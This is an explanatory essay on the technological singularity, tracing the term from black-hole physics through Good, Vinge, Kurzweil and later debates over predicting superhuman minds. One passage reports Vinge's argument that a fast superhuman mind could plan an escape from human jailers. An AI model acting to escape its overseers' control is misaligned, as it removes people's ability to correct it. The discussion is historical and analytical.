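# The technological singularity: the black-hole metaphor and the objections to it

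## What a singularity is in physics, and how the word came to be used of technology

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which AI-driven change goes beyond human understanding. Some writers use the term for the arrival of minds more intelligent than any person, others for a runaway process in which machines design better machines, and others for a pace of change that nobody can follow. The American novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name in a magazine column of January 1983, in which he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole. In 2025 and 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, said that the turning point was near or already past.

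The word "singularity" is much older than its use for technology. It is a mathematical term, and physicists use it for what general relativity predicts at the centre of a black hole.

### Singularities in mathematics

A mathematical singularity is a point where a function becomes infinite or is otherwise undefined. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. Dividing 1 by smaller and smaller numbers gives larger and larger results, and dividing 1 by zero gives no result.

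The simplest example for a quantity that changes over time is 1/(t0 − t), where t is the present date and t0 is a fixed future date. Ten years before t0 the value is 0.1. One year before, it is 1, and about nine hours before, it is 1,000. The value is finite on every date before t0, but at t0 the formula has no value. Just afterwards it gives enormous negative numbers, which mean nothing if the quantity is, say, a population. A quantity that doubles every year also becomes enormous, but its formula has a finite value for every date, so it has no singularity.

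When a formula that describes something real gives an infinite value, physicists usually conclude that they have applied it outside the range in which it works. Luminet (2025), in *A Primer on Spacetime Singularities I*, gives the example of electrodynamics. If the equations make an electromagnetic field infinite at some point, that generally shows only a limitation of the theory, because the field exists within a fixed space and time. In general relativity, however, the gravitational field *is* the shape of space and time, so where the field fails, there is no separate background in which to locate the failure.

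### Black holes

General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of spacetime, meaning space and time taken together. If enough mass collapses into a small enough ball, the curvature becomes so strong that not even light can get out. For a mass M that does not rotate, the critical size is the Schwarzschild radius,

r = 2GM/c²

where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Ten times the mass of the Sun is about 1.99 × 10³¹ kilograms. Putting that into the formula gives 2 × (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × (1.99 × 10³¹) ÷ (3.00 × 10⁸)², or roughly 29,500 metres, so a black hole of ten solar masses has a radius of about 30 kilometres. The radius grows in proportion to the mass. The Earth would have to shrink to a radius of about nine millimetres. At the other extreme, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, whose mass Herdeiro and Lemos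 (2018), in *The black hole fifty years after*, put at about 4 million Suns, has a radius of some 12 million kilometres.

The surface at this radius is the event horizon, an immaterial boundary that nothing inside can cross to get out. Nothing can travel faster than light, so the paths light can take from a given place and moment limit where anything can go next. Far from a black hole, those paths lead outward as easily as inward. Nearer to it, they tip towards the centre. At the horizon, light aimed straight outward only holds its position, and inside, every path into the future leads further in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), someone inside can no more avoid the singularity than anyone else can avoid moving forward into tomorrow.

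An event horizon looks very different from a distance than it does to someone falling through it. Clocks run slow near a large mass. If a clock hovers at distance r from the centre of a black hole of Schwarzschild radius R, a distant observer sees it tick at √(1 − R/r) times the normal rate. That is about a tenth of the normal rate at one per cent above the horizon, about a hundredth at one part in ten thousand above, and zero at the horizon itself. According to the relativity textbook at LibreTexts, a distant observer sees a falling object move more and more slowly as it approaches the horizon, while its light shifts to longer wavelengths. The observer never sees the object cross, and it dims until no instrument can detect it.

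The person falling sees no such slowdown. *10 things you should know about black holes* (2019), from the physics blog Backreaction, explains why using Einstein's equivalence principle. A small enough region of curved spacetime is indistinguishable from a flat one, so nothing in the person's immediate surroundings marks the horizon.

A person could cross a black hole's horizon without noticing only if the black hole were large. Gravity pulls harder on the feet of someone falling feet first than on the head. At the horizon of a ten-solar-mass black hole, the difference over two metres is about twenty million times the Earth's gravity, and the traveller would die long before getting there. At the horizon of the Milky Way's central black hole, the difference is about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, too little to feel.

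After that the time left is short and has a strict upper limit. *No Way Back* (Lewis and Kwan, 2007) gives the longest possible interval between horizon and singularity, measured on the faller's own watch, as πGM/c³, or about 15.5 microseconds for each solar mass. The limit is 155 microseconds for a black hole of ten solar masses, about a minute for the Milky Way's black hole, and a little over four hours for one of a billion solar masses. Someone who falls freely from far away gets only about 42 per cent of the maximum. Lewis and Kwan wanted to correct a claim, then common on physics websites, that a trapped astronaut who fires a rocket outward only dies sooner. In their calculations, a rocket can recover some of the lost time if the astronaut fires it just long enough to join the path of someone who dropped from rest at the horizon, and then switches it off. A longer burn loses time, and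 no burn can extend the fall past the limit.

What the astronaut reaches is the gravitational singularity, where general relativity gives infinite curvature and so stops working. It is tempting to picture it as a tiny, immensely dense object sitting in the middle. Strictly it is not a thing with a location, since a location needs a working geometry around it. Most definitions therefore start from the traveller's path. A spacetime is singular if it contains a path that comes to an end after a finite length and that nobody could continue by adding a piece of spacetime left out of the description. Someone on such a path would, in the phrase of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "run out of world". (The length in question is a technical one, and specialists still argue over borderline cases.)

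In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that such endings must occur under certain conditions, provided that general relativity holds and that the energy of matter is positive in a suitable sense. Many physicists take this as a sign that general relativity breaks down and must be replaced by a theory that includes quantum effects. Others hope that singularities are real and will lead to new physics. Luminet reports that Hawking argued that singularities set a fundamental limit on predicting the future, comparable to the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics. The association between singularities and unpredictability thus already existed in physics.

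### The infinity that was real and the one that was not

The Schwarzschild radius is named after Karl Schwarzschild, director of the Astrophysical Observatory at Potsdam, who volunteered for the German army in the First World War when he was over forty. According to *The Schwarzschild metric* (Fromholz, Poisson and Will, 2013), he worked out the first exact solution of Einstein's equations in a hospital bed, ill with a skin disease he had contracted on the eastern front. He published it in early 1916 and died that May.

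In its modern form the solution contains the factor 1 − R/r, where R is the Schwarzschild radius and r is a measure of distance from the centre. The factor multiplies the time part of the formula and divides the radial part. At the horizon, where r = R, the factor is zero, so the formula divides by zero. At the centre, where r = 0, R/r is infinite. The formula therefore appears singular at the horizon as well as at the centre.

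The difference lies in the coordinates, the labels that physicists attach to events in order to calculate. Longitude, for example, is undefined at the North Pole because all the meridians meet there, but the surface itself is ordinary. To tell a fault in the coordinates from a fault in the geometry, physicists calculate a quantity that is the same in any coordinates. For Schwarzschild's solution, one such measure of curvature is 12R²/r⁶. At the horizon, where r = R, it equals 12/R⁴, which is finite, and small when the black hole is large. At r = 0 it is infinite, and no change of coordinates removes that.

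Schwarzschild could hardly have seen this, because his coordinates did not cover the true singularity. Einstein's papers of November 1915 required a particular kind of coordinates, so Schwarzschild used a radial coordinate ρ, related to the modern r by r³ = ρ³ + b, where b is a constant. He wanted his solution to behave well everywhere except at the mass itself, which he placed at ρ = 0, so he set b = R³. But ρ = 0 then corresponds to r = R, which is the event horizon. Fromholz and colleagues say the resulting confusion did not clear up fully until the 1960s.

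Physicists meanwhile called the horizon the "Schwarzschild singularity". In 1924 Arthur Eddington wrote down coordinates that run smoothly across it, apparently without realising their significance. In 1939 Einstein argued that black holes could not form. In the same year Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder showed that a collapsing star, in its own frame of reference, passes through the Schwarzschild radius without resistance and goes on collapsing. David Finkelstein rediscovered Eddington's coordinates in 1958 and found that the horizon can be crossed in only one direction.

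The names physicists used in these years reflected the two points of view. Soviet physicists said "frozen star", for what a distant observer sees, while their American and European colleagues said "collapsed star", for what happens to the star itself. According to Herdeiro and Lemos, the physicist Robert Dicke was comparing these objects to the Black Hole of Calcutta, an overcrowded prison cell, by about 1960. The journalist Ann Ewing first used "black hole" in print, in *Science News Letter* in January 1964, but the term came into general use only after John Wheeler adopted it in a lecture in December 1967 and an article the next year.

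### From mathematics to machines

The word "singularity" was applied to human affairs before the term "black hole" was in use. In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memoir of his friend, the mathematician and computing pioneer who had died the year before, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, so the phrase may be von Neumann's or his own, and he did not explain it.

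Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function 1/z has a simpler kind of singularity at z = 0, where its size grows without limit from whichever direction z approaches. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity there. As z approaches zero through positive numbers, the function grows without limit. Through negative numbers it shrinks to zero, and along the imaginary axis it circles endlessly at a constant size. In any region around zero, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. Taken literally, an essential singularity in history would be a point near which events settle into no pattern at all, not just one where a curve rises steeply.

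Perhaps that reads too much into a remark between friends. But the metaphor was almost certainly first borrowed from mathematics. On the next page Ulam wrote that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", another term from complex analysis, which means extending a function beyond the region where it was first known.

The idea of superhuman machines, which Ulam's sentence does not mention, came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting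 "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He would not guess how its successors would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Although Good did not call it a singularity, his account already contained much of the later idea, including both the runaway process and the admission that people could not foresee where it led.

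Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, by his own account. He first put the idea in print in a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. The main passage is reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point as impossible to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". From then on, people would no longer be able to understand the world. He was referring to the gravitational singularity, and the passage does not mention the event horizon, which some later writers prefer as the metaphor.

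Vinge's immediate worry was that the singularity was already troubling his fellow science-fiction writers, because it made a realistic interstellar future impossible to extrapolate. In his view, an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge came across Ulam's memoir while looking for precursors for a longer essay, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he agreed that von Neumann, too, had expected technology to make the future unknowable, but said this was "not quite the same thing". Von Neumann expected it to result from technological progress in general, while Vinge expected it to happen because "technology creates something that is smarter than human".

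Other writers did not keep to that distinction. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog*, a character explains the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that people are overwhelmed trying to keep up, which is closer to Ulam's version than to Vinge's. Philosophers, however, have often gone back to Good. Chalmers opens *The Singularity* with machines that create more intelligent machines in turn, and says this explosion "is now often known as the 'singularity'".

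## The singularity as a limit on prediction

For Vinge and the writers who follow him most closely, the word "singularity" means that people cannot foresee what comes next. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the "Event Horizon" school and distinguished its core claim from a stronger one. The core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a future shaped by better minds will differ in kind from the present. The stronger claim, the event-horizon thesis, is that only a mind at least as good as a superhuman one can know what it would do, so the future after such minds exist is absolutely unpredictable. Vinge sometimes put it nearly that strongly. In a 1995 interview with *Wired* magazine, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he said he chose the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that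 point".

### Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge gave his reasons most fully in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the paper he presented at the NASA-sponsored symposium. He began with four ways technology might produce a greater-than-human mind. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network might "wake up" together with the people who use it. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Having several routes made him more confident that one would succeed. The first three depend on better hardware, and because hardware was improving steadily, he concluded that he would be surprised if such a mind appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

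Vinge argued that animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, in which the world "acts as its own simulator". People can simulate what would happen in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave the human past as far behind as people have left the lower animals. These machines would also work on making still more intelligent minds, which is Good's intelligence explosion.

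Vinge concluded from this that "our old models must be discarded" once such minds exist. He did not spell out his reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. Forecasts of society extrapolate from a past in which human minds set the pace and made the decisions. Once other minds do both, the past is a poor guide. Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the event, and the one he offered was the rise of humankind. This analogy is thin support for a claim about what anyone can ever know. It makes it plausible that a large gap in ability changes the world, but it doesn't show how much the weaker party could have worked out beforehand.

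In Vinge's account, how strange the world would be after the singularity depends on how the new minds surpass ours. He called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it thinks as a person does, only much faster. People can reason about such a mind by imagining themselves in its place, as Vinge did to argue that nobody could keep one safely locked up. If jailers think a million times more slowly than their prisoner, the prisoner can spend ten years planning an escape while they experience about five minutes. A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ in quality. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. He thought ideas of good and evil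 would no longer fit, because they assume separate and lasting selves.

These are predictions, though, and the essay contains many more. Vinge expected mass unemployment on the way to the singularity, thought competition would defeat any ban, and considered human extinction possible. He wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", but he evidently believed he could predict some of what lay behind it.

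Vinge did not count the wealth that new technology might bring as a singularity. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants had guessed that single brain cells compute far more than most researchers assumed. If they were right, the computers of the day might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Hardware would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. People would own some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". Vinge thought that this would probably look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress, much as the molecular biologist Gunther Stent had forecast in 1969. Human minds would still be running such a world, and other human minds could follow what they did.

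### The novelist's version of the problem

Vinge ran into the difficulty as a writer long before he named it. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence by experimenters. He never wrote the important sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment, but he once tried something similar. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could. He learned to keep supermen offstage, or to show them as children, in disguise or in their dotage. The online encyclopedia Arbital reproduces his account in its entry *Vinge's Law*.

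Yudkowsky later turned this into a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, and described some limited ways to cheat. An author can plant a useful object three chapters before the hero needs it, set only puzzles that the hero can solve, or decree that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This makes the character faster, which is Vinge's weak superhumanity, but strong superhumanity remains as hard to write as before. Vinge avoided the problem in his *Zones of Thought* novels by inventing a galaxy where the maximum possible intelligence falls towards the centre, so that he could set stories in regions where no superhuman mind can function.

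*If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), on the blog Classics of Science Fiction, calls Campbell's idea silly. It points out that Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed, and that science writers describe the sensory worlds of other species without being able to share them. But a story about a rocket only has to say that the rocket flies, while a story about a superhuman character has to show what the character decides, and the author has to think of that decision first. The difficulty Campbell raised therefore applies to particular decisions, and an author can still describe the character from outside, by what it achieves.

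### Stewart Brand's black hole

Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* and helped set up the Long Now Foundation to encourage very long-term thinking, took the comparison with black holes further than Vinge had. In *The Singularity* (1999), he first quoted Hawking's remark that at the singularity inside a black hole "our ability to predict the future would break down". To describe the human equivalent, he drew on *Across Realtime*, a book in which Vinge joined several of his stories from the 1980s. Its characters emerge from sealed devices called "bobbles" to find that civilisation and the rest of humanity have vanished. They piece together that innovations that used to take years had begun to take months and then days, before the record stops.

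Brand reported that people who used the word agreed that the future would become unpredictable but disagreed about what would cause this. Enthusiasts for nanotechnology, the engineering of individual molecules, expected the turning point to be a tiny machine that could copy itself. Others expected computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology to speed one another up until they fused. Vinge proposed machine intelligence, or machine-enhanced intelligence, that takes over its own improvement, though he also allowed that the internet might suddenly awaken. Some enthusiasts dated the "techno-rapture" to about 2035.

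Brand thought the metaphor appealed to people because it matched how the pace of events already felt. A black hole's gravity stretches a falling traveller "like taffy". The accelerating future pulls at people in the same way, he wrote, and the harder it pulls, the more parts of them resist, until they are in a sense dismembered. He feared the same would happen to society. Some people would keep up with each new technology and pass over the horizon, out of sight. Others would fall behind, still feeling its pull but no longer able to see it, and only those near the leading edge would find the world comprehensible.

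The physics fits Brand's analogy quite well. The stretching comes from the difference in pull between head and feet, so the damage in the analogy would come from the difference in pace between leaders and laggards, whatever the overall pace. A black hole also continues to attract objects outside it, even though its interior can't be observed from there. However, an event horizon limits what outsiders can observe, which is a weaker limit than one on what they can predict. General relativity still describes an astronaut's fall beyond the horizon and fails only at the singularity.

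Brand's warning about haste does not depend on the analogy, or on whether a singularity ever comes. He wrote that the mere prospect of one was changing behaviour. People spoke of the near future in months instead of years, and of the distant future in years instead of decades or centuries. They treated whatever lay decades away as "not just unknown, but unknowable". Anyone who believes that has no distant consequences to weigh, so haste becomes a virtue instead of a vice, and conduct that once looked reckless becomes "swift and decisive action". Brand was giving his impression of the late 1990s and offered no measurements to support it, but his reasoning is sound. He found the singularity frightening and assumed that humanity would "somehow dodge it or finesse it", partly by warning about it early and building in correctives, which make sense only if people can foresee something of what needs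 correcting.

### Predicting a stronger player

The usual argument for the event-horizon thesis comes from chess. IBM's program Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by four points to two in 1996 and defeated him the next year, according to Arbital's *Deep Blue*. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot reliably predict them. Deep Blue's own programmers couldn't either. Given the code and enough years, they could have worked out a move by hand, but only by repeating the machine's calculation, long after the game had ended.

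The argument is sound when applied to predicting Deep Blue's moves, but not when extended to their consequences. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that the programmers knew Deep Blue would try to win, and that they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

Arbital shows how this is possible with an imaginary second machine, RandomBlue. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a spectator, with no idea which it will choose, gives each of them a 5 per cent chance. RandomBlue picks its move by lottery, using exactly the spectator's odds. The spectator's forecast of the next move is now the same for both machines, yet the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Surprises also mean opposite things. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked poor, its opponent should worry, because it has probably seen something that the opponent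 missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered. What the spectator knows about the result therefore goes beyond any list of odds on single moves. (A spectator who could calculate every line of play to its end would not have this extra knowledge, because the odds and the result would then fit together completely.)

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat the point using the modern chess program Stockfish 17 in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its exact actions and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal.

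Yudkowsky set out the conditions for this kind of prediction in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a friend. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. This requires knowing that the friend wants to get there, can plan well enough to do so, and knows the city. One reader commented that this is not mysterious, since someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without being able to say when the heating will switch on.

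These conditions are harder to meet outside chess. One has to know which side is stronger, which can be difficult even in chess. The two Deep Blue matches had different winners, and Kasparov has written that IBM "redoubled its efforts" before the second. More seriously, one has to know the goal. The rules of chess define winning, and Yudkowsky stressed that he could predict the result of Kasparov's games because he knew what Kasparov was trying to do. If a superhuman mind's goals are unknown, one can predict only that it will achieve them, and can infer almost nothing about what the world would then look like.

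People can still infer a little about a smarter mind. Arbital gives the example of people who find a giant alien machine. They might recognise pipes, or superconducting cables that carry power efficiently, without knowing the machine's ultimate purpose, because many purposes require energy. People could therefore be more confident about a mind's intermediate steps than about its final goals. In a simple enough closed game, such as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no intelligence can surprise them by doing better.

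### Hanson's critics and Vinge's answers

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, including physicists, philosophers and novelists, and Vinge replied to all of them. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collects the exchange, which continued for two weeks in September on an open mailing list. In his replies, Vinge remarked that these critics mostly objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas the people he had talked to before mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one.

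Vinge had said that people would understand superhuman minds about as well as goldfish understand people. Hanson replied that a less intelligent creature is not always unable to understand a more intelligent one. Goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot handle abstract ideas, whereas people can, and have sciences of mind that apply to minds very different from their own. He thought the future would become gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looked, as it always has, with no point beyond which prediction was impossible. Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, argued from the theory of computation that a human being with enough time and memory could follow any reasoning a superhuman mind produced, just as an old computer can slowly run a new one's calculations. On the mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney argued that even a butterfly has a crude model of people as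 large things to avoid, and that this model is correct as far as it goes.

Vinge answered Hanson, "I certainly do not have any killer argument to counter this." His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, while its unconscious faculties coordinated vast amounts of information. Such a mind would resemble a human being with extraordinarily good intuition, which people can imagine. Vinge could have pressed harder the point that Hanson and Sullivan showed only that people might eventually understand a superhuman mind, and that an explanation that takes a century to absorb is no use for a forecast.

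The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to making unpredictability part of the definition. He wrote that it is a very strong claim that nobody *can* know anything about the world after the singularity, and that people who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. Brand soon worried about the same loss of interest in consequences. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that it would have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. He also predicted that if there were several competing agents, economic reasoning would apply to some of their behaviour.

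That last suggestion would let us predict the machine's goals, and from them much of the future, but only if its makers succeed in giving it the values they intended. Bostrom also conceded that someone who knew the dominant goal exactly might still be unable to work out which arrangement of the world would serve it best, or what living in that world would be like.

The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that calling the future unpredictable ought to mean giving every possible future the same odds, which nobody is forced to do. The outcome of the 1996 American presidential election was uncertain beforehand, but Bill Clinton was a strong favourite over Bob Dole. Predictions are safer when they concern limits set by physics. Nielsen cited two groups of researchers who showed in 1982, using only facts known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can thus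 discover limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity people could attain any goal they could state and measure, but he accepted that Nielsen had found exceptions. Nielsen doubted, however, that such limits would help much in predicting how politics, society or the economy would develop.

Whether economics could fill that gap remained in dispute. Max More, another philosopher, expected a superintelligence to need money, experiments and the cooperation of others, which would hold it to the pace of slower organisations. Vinge still thought the transition would be extremely fast. When Hanson later published an article on the economics of the singularity, Vinge praised its "spectacular insights" but added that "weirdness necessarily leaks" into the later part, in a comment that Hanson quoted on his blog. That weirdness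 is a problem for economic reasoning of this sort, which presupposes many separate agents who trade and compete. Bostrom suspected there might be only one agent, and Vinge's merging and dividing selves would be hard even to count.

During the debate Vinge reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In a message to the list on 7 September, Hanson wrote that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Less than two weeks later, Hanson complained that the concept now seemed to amount to big changes following the arrival of superhumans. He had a point, since Vinge could not defend the bold event-horizon thesis and had retreated to a claim that few of his critics would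 have disputed.

On the list, Vinge also agreed that "horizon" would be the better word for people who became superhuman themselves, since they would see further as they advanced. He kept "singularity" because he doubted that they would still be the same people. Similarly, it would be odd to describe a child as an embryo that has moved its horizon.

In a September 2005 talk, Vinge said that what lies beyond the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Two years later he made the stronger claim that it is as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm".

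### Vinge on futures without a singularity

The flatworm comes from *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a talk Vinge gave for the Long Now Foundation. He said that if a singularity is coming, long-term thinking is impractical almost by definition. If one is not coming, plans for more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal, so he asked what they should take into account. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

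In his account of how it might fail to happen, nobody ever learns to write the software. He had sketched the idea in 1998 as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", Moore's law being the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. The counterpoint, which he did not put forward as true, is that the most a software system can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware:

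S = k log H

where S is the effectiveness of the software, H is the power of the hardware and k is a constant. Raising H from a thousand units to a million doubles S. Doubling S again takes a million million units.

In the 2007 version, automation projects grow larger and fail more spectacularly. Customers stop wanting faster chips because nobody can use them properly, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends although physics would have allowed it to continue. In 2040 elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes ask where the singularity is. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams. In 1998 he had said he would bet on failure if programming remained a branch of engineering, and on the singularity if builders of large systems turned to less deterministic, more biological methods. Today's leading AI systems are much closer to the second approach, because they are neural networks that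 developers train on data instead of writing line by line.

Vinge described three long-term futures beyond the Age of Failed Dreams. In "A Return to MADness", nations go back to threatening each other with nuclear annihilation, this time under environmental stress. In "The Golden Age", population declines peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and civilisation lasts for tens of thousands of years. "The Wheel of Time" is a cycle of disasters and recoveries, which he feared was much more plausible than the Golden Age. Nobody knows how severe such collapses would be or how long they would last, but the worst could kill everyone.

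He admitted that "Who knows?" was a frequent catchphrase of the talk. This ignorance came from having only one civilisation's history to learn from, and had nothing to do with superhuman minds. An individual, by contrast, can find out which drugs are deadly from what happened to other people, and can get advice on diet from research such as the Framingham study, which has followed the health of residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948.

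Vinge proposed founding self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. That would first require cutting the cost of reaching orbit, which was then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, by at least a factor of ten. Over the centuries, the settlements could develop dozens or even thousands of separate human histories and compare their experience by radio. He thought that space settlement would probably be important after a singularity too, but "embedded in inconceivabilities".

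## The singularity as a point on a growth curve

Vinge tied the singularity to the arrival of a superhuman mind and used the steady improvement of hardware mainly to estimate when that would happen. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil starts from the improvement itself. The key idea of *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, is that the pace of technological change is accelerating. If it accelerates regularly enough, the singularity is a point on a curve, and anyone who measures the curve can estimate its date.

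### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that each stage of evolution, and later of technology, produces the tools that make the next stage faster. He concluded that progress grows exponentially and that even the rate of exponential growth is rising. The twenty-first century would therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade gives roughly that figure. If the first decade runs at twice the 2000 rate, it is worth 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, and all ten add up to 20,460.

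Kurzweil accepts that any single technology levels off. Engineers could shrink vacuum tubes only so far, but transistors replaced the tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. He argues that a new technology takes over as the old one slows, so computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

In *So what is the singularity?* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within 25 years. He usually gives the date as 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the machines. He calls this event the Singularity.

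In this forecast, 2045 is when a smooth curve passes a level that Kurzweil considers high enough to call the singularity. Nothing becomes infinite that year. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, or one every six and a half months if they were spread evenly over the 16 years from 2029. On the same curve, a millionfold increase would come in about 2040 and a trillionfold increase in about 2050.

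As evidence, Kurzweil's book includes a chart, "Countdown to Singularity", of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to follow, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present. To answer the suspicion that he had picked milestones to suit his case, Kurzweil also plotted 15 lists from different sources, which showed much the same slope.

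### The speed argument

An older argument does lead to an infinity. The American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published it in 1985. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI programs running on those computers then take over the engineers' work. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total is

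2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

After each term, the sum is short of 4 by the length of that term, so the gap halves every time. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years.

Yudkowsky made the same argument in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), and Chalmers discusses it in *The Singularity* as a "speed explosion". He distinguishes this from Good's intelligence explosion, because machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. A speed explosion alone would produce only what Vinge calls weakly superhuman minds.

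The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed does not have to double with each generation of machines to become infinite in a finite time. If the speeds rise as the squares, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the total time is 2 × (1 + ¼ + ⅑ + …), or about 3.3 years. If they rise only as 1, 2, 3, 4, the total is 2 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …) years, which grows without limit, so the speed never becomes infinite.

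The argument holds only if every part of the work speeds up along with the thinking, and if a later doubling takes no more thought than an earlier one. Sustaining Moore's law has in fact taken more and more labour and capital.

### Which curves reach infinity

In August 2026 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out in general when growth of this kind reaches infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation common in economics:

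dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is some measure of an AI system's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r sets how strongly ability affects the speed of further improvement. When r is 1, a system with twice the ability improves twice as fast. When r is 2, it improves four times as fast.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 0.25 a year. For r = 1 the solution is the exponential e^(0.25t), which doubles every 2.8 years. For r = 2 it is

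A = 4/(4 − t)

where t is the time in years.

| Years from the start | A when r = 1 | A when r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 2.65 | 40 |
| 3.996 | 2.72 | 1,000 |

The doublings in the last column take two years, one year and then six months, so Solomonoff's series is the case r = 2. A passes 1,000 a day and a half before the four-year mark and a million about two minutes before it. The formula divides by zero at four years. The exponential curve takes almost 28 years to reach 1,000.

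Ord's test for other rules is to add up the time that the climb takes. If ability improves at a speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and the climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

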